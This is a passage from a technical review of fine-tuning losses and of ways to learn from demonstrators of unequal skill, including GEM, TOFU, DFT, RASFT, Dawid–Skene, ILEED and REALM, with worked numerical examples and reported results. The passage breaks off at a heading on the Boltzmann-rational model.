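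Suppose again that a single token decides between A, B and C, and that the model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T=0.5$ the sharpened probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three scores:

| Token demonstrated | Log loss: A, B, C | GEM: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40, −0.30, −0.10 | +0.22, −0.20, −0.02 |
| B | −0.60, +0.70, −0.10 | −0.78, +0.80, −0.02 |
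| C | −0.60, −0.30, +0.90 | −0.78, −0.20, +0.98 |
| Average over the ten writers | 0, 0, 0 | −0.18, +0.10, +0.08 |

When the recorded answer is A, GEM makes an update about half as large as the log loss does, because the model already gives A a high probability at the lower temperature. In the earlier example, the model starts with a probability of one third for each answer and sees only A. After ten steps, the log loss brings A to 0.93 and B to 0.03, while GEM brings A to 0.80 and B to 0.10. With a single recorded answer, both losses eventually push its probability toward 1, but GEM takes much longer.

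With all ten writers in the data, GEM moves probability from A to both B and C. It settles where $\pi_T$ equals the writers' shares. The model itself then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the wrong answer has nearly double its share among the writers. This is the same distribution as training with the log loss and then sampling at a temperature of $1/T$, or 2. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that real fine-tuning stops before reaching this point, so in practice GEM and a higher decoding temperature give different models.

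### TOFU: more weight for unexpected tokens

Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM with the focal loss, which computer vision researchers use when some classes are rare. The focal loss multiplies the log loss by $(1-\pi)^\gamma$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the recorded token. With a one-hot target, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$g(\pi) = (1-\pi)^\gamma - \gamma\,\pi\,(1-\pi)^{\gamma-1}\log\pi$$

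For $\gamma=3$, the factor is 1.29 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.39 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model gives low probability, and those with high probability have almost no effect. The TOFU loss (short for tempered focal) applies this factor to GEM's gradient, with $\gamma=3$ and $T=0.8$.

They tested the losses on the six models that had lost variety after fine-tuning on Alpaca. On short stories, the overlap between a model's answers was 22 to 25 after training with the log loss, 11 to 14 with GEM and 11 to 13 with TOFU. A language model judge scored most of the TOFU stories 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on a 5-point scale. Another loss designed for variety, λ-PR, cut the overlap to between 4 and 5, but the quality score fell to 3 or below for most models, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a loss works. The stories in the main tests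 were also very short, at most 64 tokens.

In mathematics, TOFU had the highest share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, for all three models on all three tests. Its average success rate was usually no better, and sometimes much worse. On school mathematics, the share solved at least once by one model with 7 billion parameters rose from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent, while its average success rate fell from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the researchers sampled from the log-loss models at temperature 1 but from the GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, where results were more stable.

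### Variety only where the text can branch

Most tokens in a worked solution have only one sensible value, such as the "15" after "5 × 3 =". *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when training rewards entropy at every token. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the distance to a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, so the reward raises the probability of nonsense tokens along with good alternatives. A small reward hardly changed the model, a large one made training unstable, and a moderate one did not improve accuracy. The average score on three tests of general knowledge and science fell from 51.3 to 50.4. Restricting the reward to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy raised the average to 52.3.

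Their own method, CurioSFT, keeps the log loss and adds a second target, which comes from a slowly updated copy of the model at a raised temperature. A higher temperature preserves the order of the tokens, so the extra probability goes mainly to continuations that the model already finds plausible. For a token with entropy $H_t$, the method aims to raise the entropy by

$$\Delta_t = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-2(H_t-1.2)}}$$

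nats, and then searches for the temperature, between 1.1 and 1.5, that comes closest. A token with an entropy of 0.1 gets a target increase of 0.05, and one with an entropy of 2 gets 0.42.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 48.5 after ordinary SFT, 49.3 with GEM and 51.0 with CurioSFT. After reinforcement learning, the gain from CurioSFT averaged 5.0 points. GEM left the model with more entropy than CurioSFT did (0.66 against 0.43) but a lower score, so where a model is uncertain seems to matter more than how uncertain it is overall.

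SED-SFT, the method of Chen and colleagues, is simpler. It adds up the probabilities of the model's two likeliest tokens at each position. Where the sum is low, several continuations are plausible, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\pi + \left(\pi-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

with $\pi$ again the probability of the recorded token. In the main setting, this applies to about 30 per cent of positions. The added term is smallest at a probability of one half, but the sum of the two terms keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. SED-SFT therefore slows the approach to certainty, as GEM does, and doesn't change where it ends. At a probability of 0.9, the push on the recorded token drops from 0.10 to 0.03.

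Right after fine-tuning, SED-SFT did slightly worse than the log loss on eight mathematics tests. After reinforcement learning it scored higher, with 57.2 against 56.0 for one model and 37.7 against 35.7 for another. The second gain nearly disappeared when the researchers applied the term to 20 or 50 per cent of positions instead of 30, so it may be partly due to a lucky choice of percentage.

### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

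None of these methods uses information about whether an answer is good. A common way to add it is to train only on the demonstrations that succeeded. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) builds on older work in reinforcement learning to explain what this filtering achieves.

Let $p(y)$ be the share of demonstrators who give answer $y$, and let every answer that the model might give have a positive share. The model's expected reward is then

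$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\,R(y)$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at $u=1$. Applying this to the ratio $\pi(y)/p(y)$ gives, for rewards that are never negative,

$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_y p(y)R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right) = \sum_y p(y)R(y)\log\pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only the successful demonstrations contribute to the last sum, so maximising it means minimising the log loss on them. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward when the model matches the demonstrators, and becomes looser as the model moves away from them.

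Their example has two actions. Pulling the left lever succeeds half the time, and pulling the right lever always succeeds. The demonstrator chooses between them at random and so earns 0.75 on average. After filtering, the data contains twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT copies this and pulls left a third of the time, for a reward of

$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = \tfrac56$$

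That is better than the demonstrator but below the maximum reward of 1. A policy that always pulled right would earn 1, but its log loss would be infinite because some of the successful demonstrations are left pulls. Filtering also removes the failures, which were the evidence against the left lever.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution $q$ and apply the same inequality to $\pi(y)/q(y)$:

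$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,R(y)\log\pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

Each successful demonstration now has an importance weight, $q(y)/p(y)$. The bound is exact when $q$ equals $\pi$, so the method uses a slightly older copy of the model as $q$ and keeps updating it. In the example, if training fits the weighted data perfectly, the odds of pulling right double each round. The share of left pulls falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and approaches zero.

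The same feedback can do harm when two answers are equally good but one is slightly overrepresented in the sample by chance, because that answer's advantage also compounds each round. Qin and Springenberg warn that the policy can collapse onto a single action and that the weights can grow without limit, so they clip or smooth the weights.

They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 selected solutions written by Google's Gemini. Nobody outside Google knows how likely Gemini was to write each solution, so they used the starting model's probabilities in place of $p$. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 56.7 per cent with ordinary SFT and 66.7 per cent with the weighted method, a difference of three problems out of 30. Wu and colleagues later found that the weighted method did worse than ordinary SFT on some tests with Llama models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, it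 scored 5.1 per cent and ordinary SFT scored 8.7 per cent.

When demonstrations come with quality scores, the same derivation supports repeating the better ones more often. In a simulated walking task with data of mixed quality, SFT on filtered data scored 58.8. Repeating the better demonstrations raised this to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. With data from expert policies only, all three scored about 109, so weighting by quality evidently helps mainly when the demonstrators differ in quality.

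### Trusting the model's own probabilities

Many recent methods need no scores because they weight each token by how likely the model already finds it. The simplest is the modified loss that Wu and colleagues call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's log loss by the token's probability. The weight counts as a constant, and $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, so DFT in effect maximises

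$$\sum_y p(y)\,\pi(y)$$

which is the probability that the model's choice matches the demonstrator's. A copy of the ten writers matches a randomly chosen writer 46 per cent of the time, while a model that always gives A does so 60 per cent of the time. With unlimited data, DFT therefore learns to always give the most common answer, as greedy decoding would. It removes scattered errors such as C, but removes B as well.

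This is nearly the reverse of TOFU. The following table compares the push on the recorded token when only one other token is plausible, with $T=0.5$ and $\gamma=3$:

| Model's probability for the recorded token | Log loss | GEM | TOFU | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

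Unlike TOFU, which treats a surprising token as something to learn, DFT treats it as something to ignore, even when it would correct the model's own mistake. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.99, and the demonstrations are correct. If training adjusts the tokens' scores directly with a step size of 1, the log loss makes the right token more likely than the wrong one in three steps, while DFT needs more than 50. Using DFT to keep a model from learning demonstrators' errors therefore also slows the correction of the model's own errors, especially those it is most confident about.

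*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a penalty to DFT for moving away from the starting model. This makes training more stable, but gives the starting model's predictions even more influence. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) weights each demonstration by 1 minus the model's current success rate on the problem, so a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 0.1. This prevents needless sharpening on problems the model already solves reliably, but still treats every demonstration as correct.

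RASFT, by Miao and colleagues, tests the model's beliefs before relying on them. The model attempts a problem a few times and a program checks the final answers. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, the demonstration gets the weight

$$W = W_{\min} + (1-s)(W_{\max}-W_{\min})$$

RASFT also trains the model on its own correct solutions, so a problem can have several right answers in the training data. It rescales the weights for each problem to add up to 1. It also multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, as DFT does, and by a clipped factor that shrinks as the model moves away from its starting point.

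| Method (mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters) | Average over six tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 13.5 |
| RASFT without the token probabilities | 14.4 |
| DFT | 24.2 |
| RASFT without the model's own attempts | 25.1 |
| RASFT | 27.7 |

Most of the improvement over SFT thus depends on the token probabilities rather than the checked attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RASFT was only 0.3 points better than DFT. RASFT also needs a program that can check answers, but it never checks the demonstration itself. A wrong demonstration gets the largest weight on the problems that the model can't solve.

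### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can also leave the loss alone and repair the model afterwards. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early checkpoint, $w_0$, with those of a late one, $w_t$:

$$w = \delta w_0 + (1-\delta)w_t$$

The early checkpoint came from one pass through the data, and $\delta$ was usually set to one half. The technique, WiSE-FT, comes from earlier work on making fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data, and it doesn't make the final model slower to run.

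To explain how the averaged model can do well with both one attempt and many, Dang and colleagues look at the error rate $e$ on each problem. The chance of solving a problem in two attempts, averaged over the test, is

$$\text{pass@}2 = 1-\left(\bar e^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(e)\right)$$

With an average error of 0.5, pass@2 is 75 per cent if the error is the same on every problem, but only 50 per cent if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest (a variance of 0.25). Longer SFT lowered the average error but raised the variance, and a higher temperature did the opposite. Averaging checkpoints lowered both. When a majority vote or a reward model chose among many attempts, the averaged model did 5 to 7 per cent better than the last checkpoint on a set of competition problems. It also gained more from later reinforcement learning, with less data.

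Dang and colleagues present this as a surprising empirical finding. Averaging parameters differs from averaging probabilities, so the method is not guaranteed to work for another model. If both checkpoints have learned the same mistake from the demonstrators, the averaged model will presumably make it too.

### Which assumption each method relaxes

For the ten writers, we can calculate where some of these losses lead with unlimited data:

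| Training method | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| GEM, $T=0.5$ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log loss on answers that passed a check | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last method keeps B and drops C, and it does so because someone checked the answers. The methods tested on language models fall out as follows:

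| Method | Determinism | Optimality | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM and TOFU | relaxed | kept | short creative answers, mathematics, factual questions, safety |
| CurioSFT and SED-SFT | relaxed where several tokens are plausible | kept | mathematics; for CurioSFT also general knowledge |
| Importance-weighted SFT | relaxed by keeping every accepted answer, but the weights can undo this | relaxed as far as the filter is reliable | mathematics, science, simulated robots |
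| DFT | strengthened | relaxed for rare errors | mathematics, programming |
| RASFT | relaxed by adding the model's own correct answers | relaxed in part | mathematics, programming |
| Checkpoint averaging | relaxed | kept | mathematics |

Most of these tests use mathematics problems, and other models wrote most of the demonstrations. The results therefore provide little evidence about human writers who disagree about how to write a letter or a story, where no program can check the answers.

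The rankings also change from one experiment to the next. On mathematics, GEM did better than the log loss in Wang and colleagues' tests but worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. DFT did far better than ordinary SFT in the experiments with RASFT but matched it in those with CurioSFT. The starting models, demonstrations and sampling temperatures all differed across the experiments.

Even within one experiment, the best loss can depend on whether reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DFT scored 54.2 right after fine-tuning, against 43.3 for the log loss, but its answers overlapped with one another more than those from the other three losses compared. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the log loss scored slightly higher, at 56.0 against 55.4 for DFT.

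## How can training use demonstrators of unequal skill?

The losses in the previous section do not depend on who wrote an answer. DFT, for example, gives a surprising token little weight whether an expert or a careless annotator wrote it. If a dataset records who gave each answer, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is and give more weight to answers from more reliable people. The developer usually has to make these estimates without knowing the correct answers, because a developer who had them would train on them instead.

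### Error rates without an answer key

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often different doctors make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true condition. In their model, every annotator has a table of error rates, with the probability of each possible label for each true label. The method estimates these tables and the true labels in turn, using each to improve the other.

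Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess each label the same 200 comments as "attack" or "harmless". The two labels are equally common, and everyone errs equally often on both. All three agree on 94 comments. Rosa is outvoted on 22, Sam on 42 and Tess on 42. One round goes as follows:

1. Take the majority's label as the provisional truth.
2. Compare each person with it. Rosa matches on 178 comments (89 per cent), Sam and Tess on 158 each (79 per cent).
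3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each label is. If only Rosa called a comment an attack, "attack" gets 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.020 and "harmless" gets 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.034. The probability that Rosa is right is therefore 36 per cent.
4. Estimate everyone's accuracy again, counting each of these comments as 36 per cent of a success for Rosa and 64 per cent of one for the other two. Rosa now has 88 per cent, and Sam and Tess have 75.

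Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the estimates stop changing, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". On the third pass, when Rosa disagrees with all the others, her label becomes slightly more likely to be right than theirs. The accuracy estimates settle at 95 per cent for Rosa and 70 per cent for the others, which gives Rosa a 78 per cent chance of being right when she votes alone. If those accuracies are correct, the final labels are right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a majority vote.

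Estimating each annotator's error rate separately for each true label also makes some inaccurate annotators useful. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that someone who always swaps two labels is as informative as someone who is always right, while someone who answers "harmless" regardless of the comment has no effect on the result. They applied the method to crowdsourced labels for word meanings in sentences. It produced labels with high estimated certainty for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had low agreement, at less than half the cost of the usual procedure.

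The method needs several labels for the same item, which an SFT dataset rarely has. It also assumes that, for a given true label, annotators err independently of one another.

### Estimating skill while learning to imitate

A model that learns from everyone can take the place of the overlapping labels. If it has learned from other people's answers to similar prompts, it can predict what a competent person would say, and a developer can compare each demonstrator with that prediction. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, built this idea into a method called ILEED. For $K$ possible actions, they model demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ as

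$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = e_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-e_i(s)}{K}$$

This is the noisy-expert model with random guessing as the noise and a separate noise level for each person. The expertise $e$ is 1 for someone who follows the expert policy $\pi^*$ and 0 for someone who guesses at random. It can depend on the situation, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Training fits the policy and each person's $e$ together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Fixing every $e$ at 1 gives ordinary behaviour cloning.

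In a simulated task with moving obstacles, one of ten demonstrators acted well 99 per cent of the time and the other nine did so 1 per cent of the time. ILEED's average reward was 0.91, against 0.18 for behaviour cloning. The gains were smaller with human demonstrators. Six operators of unequal skill guided a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of their demonstrations, the average success rate was 66.4 per cent with ILEED and 61.6 per cent with a strong version of behaviour cloning, but the two methods tied at 78.0 per cent when trained on all the data. On chess endgames, ILEED correctly ordered five groups of players by rating without seeing the ratings, although its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

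ILEED can also combine the strengths of different demonstrators. In one experiment, each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one task and almost random at the other two. ILEED averaged 0.70 over the three tasks, while the best demonstrator averaged 0.44. But when the demonstrators acted well half the time on their weaker tasks, ILEED scored 0.86, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.90.

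The mixture does not always have a unique solution, as with unknown noise in general, because a better expert with more noise can produce the same answers as a worse one with less. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the solution is unique under conditions that tie a person's skill in one situation to their skill in others. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, object that ILEED models every demonstrator as a noisy version of an expert, which leaves out people with mistaken goals.

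### Confidence scores and rankings

A developer can settle some of these ambiguities by asking people to judge the demonstrations. Judges don't need to be able to do the task themselves. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, give the example of basketball fans, who can recognise good play without being good players. In their method, a judge gives an action a confidence score $r$, the probability that it came from an optimal policy. If a share $\alpha$ of all recorded actions did, Bayes' rule gives

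$$p_{\text{optimal}}(y) = \frac{r(y)\,p(y)}{\alpha}$$

so each demonstration should have the weight $r/\alpha$. For the ten writers, suppose a judge is certain that A and B are good but gives the wrong answer C a score of 0.5. The weighted shares are 63, 32 and 5 per cent, so B survives and C loses half its share. To save labour, the researchers collect scores for only a small part of the data and train a classifier to predict the rest.

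These weights can bring a model up to the level of the good demonstrations, but not beyond it. Rankings sometimes can. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start from the observation that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal. Their method, T-REX, looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A network assigns a reward to every situation, and the probability that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$ is

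$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp(R_j)}{\exp(R_i)+\exp(R_j)}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total predicted rewards. Totals of 2 and 3, for instance, give the better demonstration a 73 per cent chance of ranking higher. The researchers train the network on the log loss of the known rankings, using short clips to get many comparisons from few demonstrations. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward.

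Suppose a simulated robot moves slowly in the worst demonstration and a little faster in the best. A network that has learned "faster is better" will give even higher rewards to speeds faster than any demonstrated. On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. For the robots, the demonstrations came from a partly trained program and the rankings came from its true scores, so the task was easier than learning from people's opinions. Extrapolation also depends on the trend continuing. If the better answers in a writing dataset happen to be longer, the same method could reward answers far longer than anyone wants.

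### REALM: part skill, part guess

Ghiasvand and colleagues adapted ILEED to language models, and REALM needs no scores or rankings, only a record of who gave each label. It covers tasks with a fixed set of $K$ labels, which the prompt lists as lettered options. The model's probabilities for the letters, rescaled to add up to 1, form its policy $\pi$. For annotator $i$, the probability of label $y$ is

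$$P(y \mid x, i) = e_i\,\pi(y \mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

and the loss is the sum of $-\log P(y \mid x,i)$ over all recorded labels. Training adjusts the model and one expertise value per annotator at the same time.

The gradient shows how this protects the model from unreliable annotators. Only the first term of $P$ depends on the model, and $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{e\,\nabla\pi}{e\,\pi + (1-e)/K} = w\,\nabla\log\pi, \qquad w = \frac{e\,\pi}{e\,\pi + (1-e)/K}$$

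This is the ordinary SFT update multiplied by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, $w$ is the probability that the label came from skill rather than a guess. For example, if there are four options and the model gives the label a probability of 5 per cent, the weight is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.225), or about 0.02, for an annotator with $e = 0.1$, and 0.045/(0.045 + 0.025), or about 0.64, for one with $e = 0.9$.

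| Model's probability for the label | Weight if e = 0.1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.9 | If e = 1 (ordinary SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1 |

REALM weights a label from an annotator with low expertise roughly in proportion to the model's own probability for that label, as DFT does. For an annotator with high expertise, it stays close to SFT, so a label the model gave low probability can still correct the model. This correction is weak, though, when the probability is very low. If the model gives the right label a probability of only 0.001, that label gets a weight of 0.03 even when it comes from an annotator with expertise $e = 0.9$.

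The expertise values also learn from the model:

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial e} = \frac{\pi - 1/K}{e\,\pi + (1-e)/K}$$

An annotator's expertise value therefore rises with every label to which the model gives a higher probability than chance, and falls with every other label. Training updates the expertise values and the model together, so their relative speed matters. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, accuracy was 41 per cent when the expertise values changed slowly and 66 per cent when they changed fast enough to take effect before the model had learned the errors in the labels.

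### Results on real crowds

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on the four crowd datasets described earlier. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters. The first two columns of results are for training with one label per item, the next two are for training with all the labels, and the last is for training with gold labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary SFT, one label | REALM, one label | SFT on Dawid–Skene labels | REALM, all labels | SFT on gold labels |
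|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Sentence Polarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| GoEmotions (control) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

On WikiAttack, REALM did better with one label per item than Dawid and Skene's method did with all the labels. On WikiToxicity, majority voting did worse than ordinary SFT when both used all the labels (66.6 against 70.8 per cent), because unreliable workers often outvoted the reliable ones.

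The benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest for a typical crowd of mostly average workers, because the researchers trained only on the workers who agreed most and least with the gold labels. On WikiAttack, for example, they used the 150 best and the 150 worst.

On GoEmotions, which had no bad annotators to find, REALM's accuracy stayed within half a point of the best alternative. The raters still disagreed a lot about which emotion a comment expressed, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives their kappa as only 0.27. REALM can't use this kind of disagreement, and all the methods scored about 8 points below training on gold labels.

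### Results with simulated errors

A second set of experiments used three simulated annotators to label five multiple-choice datasets, with one label per question. In the hardest mixture, one annotator was right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent. Across all mixtures, types of error and model sizes, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

The weak annotators are right only 10 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, although the paper describes them as nearly random. On PIQA, where each question has two options, they choose the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Ordinary SFT on PIQA therefore learned to answer wrongly. The largest model, with 780 million parameters, scored 26 per cent with SFT and 76 per cent with REALM, whereas guessing would score about 50. PIQA also accounts for most of the reported growth in REALM's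 advantage as models get larger. In the hardest mixture with random errors, the average gain rises from 6.7 to 10.5 to 17.3 points from the smallest to the largest model. Without PIQA, it rises from 8.0 to 8.3 to 9.0.

REALM also worked well when annotators' errors followed a fixed rule instead of being random. The paper reports smaller gains in this case, but its rule shifts each annotator's wrong answers by a fixed number of places in the list of options. With two or three options, one annotator's shift leads back to the right answer. On the three datasets with four or five options, where this can't happen, the largest model gained 6.9 points on average in the hardest mixture, compared with 7.4 with random errors.

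The estimated expertise ranked the annotators correctly, though it is not the same as accuracy. Guessers are right $1/K$ of the time by luck, so someone with accuracy $a$ should have

$$e = \frac{Ka - 1}{K - 1}$$

With four options, an annotator who is right half the time should have an expertise of 0.33, which is what REALM estimated on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. With two options, the same accuracy gives an expertise of 0, and REALM estimated 0.01. Ghiasvand and colleagues say the method underestimates weaker annotators, but much of the difference arises because the expertise formula depends on the number of options. On PIQA, however, REALM did underestimate the reliable annotator, whose expertise should have been 0.8. Its estimates ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, depending on the mixture, because skill and guessing are hard to tell apart with only two options.

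When all three annotators labelled every question, Dawid and Skene's method did badly in the hardest mixture, with 19 per cent accuracy on OpenBookQA against 45 for ordinary SFT and 57 for REALM. The method started from the majority answer, which was often wrong, and so rated the one good annotator as unreliable. REALM also uses the language model's prior knowledge, but bad annotators can overwhelm this too. With one reliable annotator and nine bad ones, its accuracy on PIQA fell to 44 per cent.

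### Minority views and shared mistakes

All these methods estimate people's skill by how well they fit a common answer, so they can treat an unusual view as incompetence. Suppose six of the ten writers always choose A, three always choose B, which is equally good, and one always chooses the wrong answer C. If the model's starting probabilities match the share of writers who chose each answer, B has a probability of 0.3, slightly below the 1/3 of a random guess. REALM therefore lowers the expertise of those who chose B, the model learns less from them, and B becomes less likely still. Training ends with an expertise of 1 for those who chose A, 0 for everyone else, and a model that always answers A. The loss is then 0.44, compared with 0.90 for trusting all ten equally, so by that measure this result explains the data better.

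Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) showed the same effect in a simulation with 150 annotators. A majority of 80 per cent and a minority of 20 per cent held different views on some of 500 items. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid and Skene's method and four others recovered the minority's views less accurately. Their method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate right answer for each group and counts an annotator's answer as an error only when it differs from that of their own group. It recovered both groups' views, and its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for the most similar earlier method.

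To use NUTMEG, developers must know which group each annotator belongs to. This is a serious obstacle with real people, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details do little to predict how a person will rate a text. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group annotators by their behaviour instead. But people who share a misunderstanding behave much like people who share a view, so a method that estimates a separate true answer for each group will preserve misunderstandings as well as views.

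Shared mistakes are also a problem for methods that assume a single truth, because people who make the same mistake appear to confirm one another. If nine writers repeat a popular myth and one corrects it, a method that relies on agreement will rate the nine as more reliable. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a dataset in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong labels more often than independent errors would explain. They warn that Dawid and Skene's method can't separate truth from falsehood if too many annotators are consistently wrong. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the same danger for confidence weights, where the estimated confidence tends to drift towards poor demonstrations when they are the most common kind.

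### What written answers would require

REALM can't be moved unchanged from labels to free text, because it treats careless answers as random guesses, and careless people write ordinary sentences with wrong facts in them. A random guess from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of only 0.00003. If the model gives a recorded token a probability of 1 per cent, REALM's formula assigns it a weight of 0.97 even for a writer with $e = 0.1$, so it discounts almost nothing. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that free text would need a reference distribution over tokens in place of the uniform guess. A developer might estimate one from answers known to be careless, but it would have to separate poor content from differences in style.

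Estimates of skill would also have to depend on the subject, so that a good chemist isn't assumed to be a good poet. Ghiasvand and colleagues propose making expertise a function of the prompt, as ILEED does. They tested a simpler version with a separate expertise value for each of three datasets, and it beat ordinary SFT in all 27 comparisons. With hundreds of subjects and only a few answers per writer, the estimates would be much less certain.

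Scoring whole answers may be more practical. Liu and colleagues suggest modelling the quality of a writer's answers as a bell curve around a level that depends on the writer's effort. A developer could have experts score a sample of each writer's work, estimate that level and pay a bonus to writers above a threshold. If a writer's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 25 answers has a standard error of 0.2. Scoring quality also allows for several good answers, because two writers can both score well with different answers. However, someone competent has to read the answers.

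A score still doesn't show which part of an answer is bad. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, replace scores with short written critiques, which describe how far a task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct it. A language model learns to predict the critique from the situation and the action. The policy trains on expert demonstrations, with an extra loss whenever the language model gives the expert's critique a lower probability for the policy's action than for the expert's. The language model thus learns what bad actions look like from flawed demonstrations, which the policy never has to copy.

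On eight simulated control tasks, including parking a car and pushing blocks, this method worked better than the methods based on weights or rewards that the researchers compared it with. It required some expert demonstrations, and a program wrote the critiques by filling in prepared phrases using measurements such as the distance to an object. No such measurements exist for an essay or a piece of advice, so a person or another model would have to write the critiques, and their mistakes would enter the training data too.

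## How does the Boltzmann-rational model infer goals from imperfect behaviour?

REALM treats a careless answer as a random guess, so a small slip is as likely as an absurd mistake. In practice, people pick a slightly worse option more often than a terrible one. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes this from the start, because the probability that a person chooses answer $y$ grows with its reward $R(y)$:

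$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\beta R(y'))}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters. The table gives the probability of choosing the better one:

| β | Reward gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |

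At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the person always chooses the best option, or chooses among tied best options with equal probability. An optimal demonstrator in this model can therefore still be stochastic.

### Where the formula comes from

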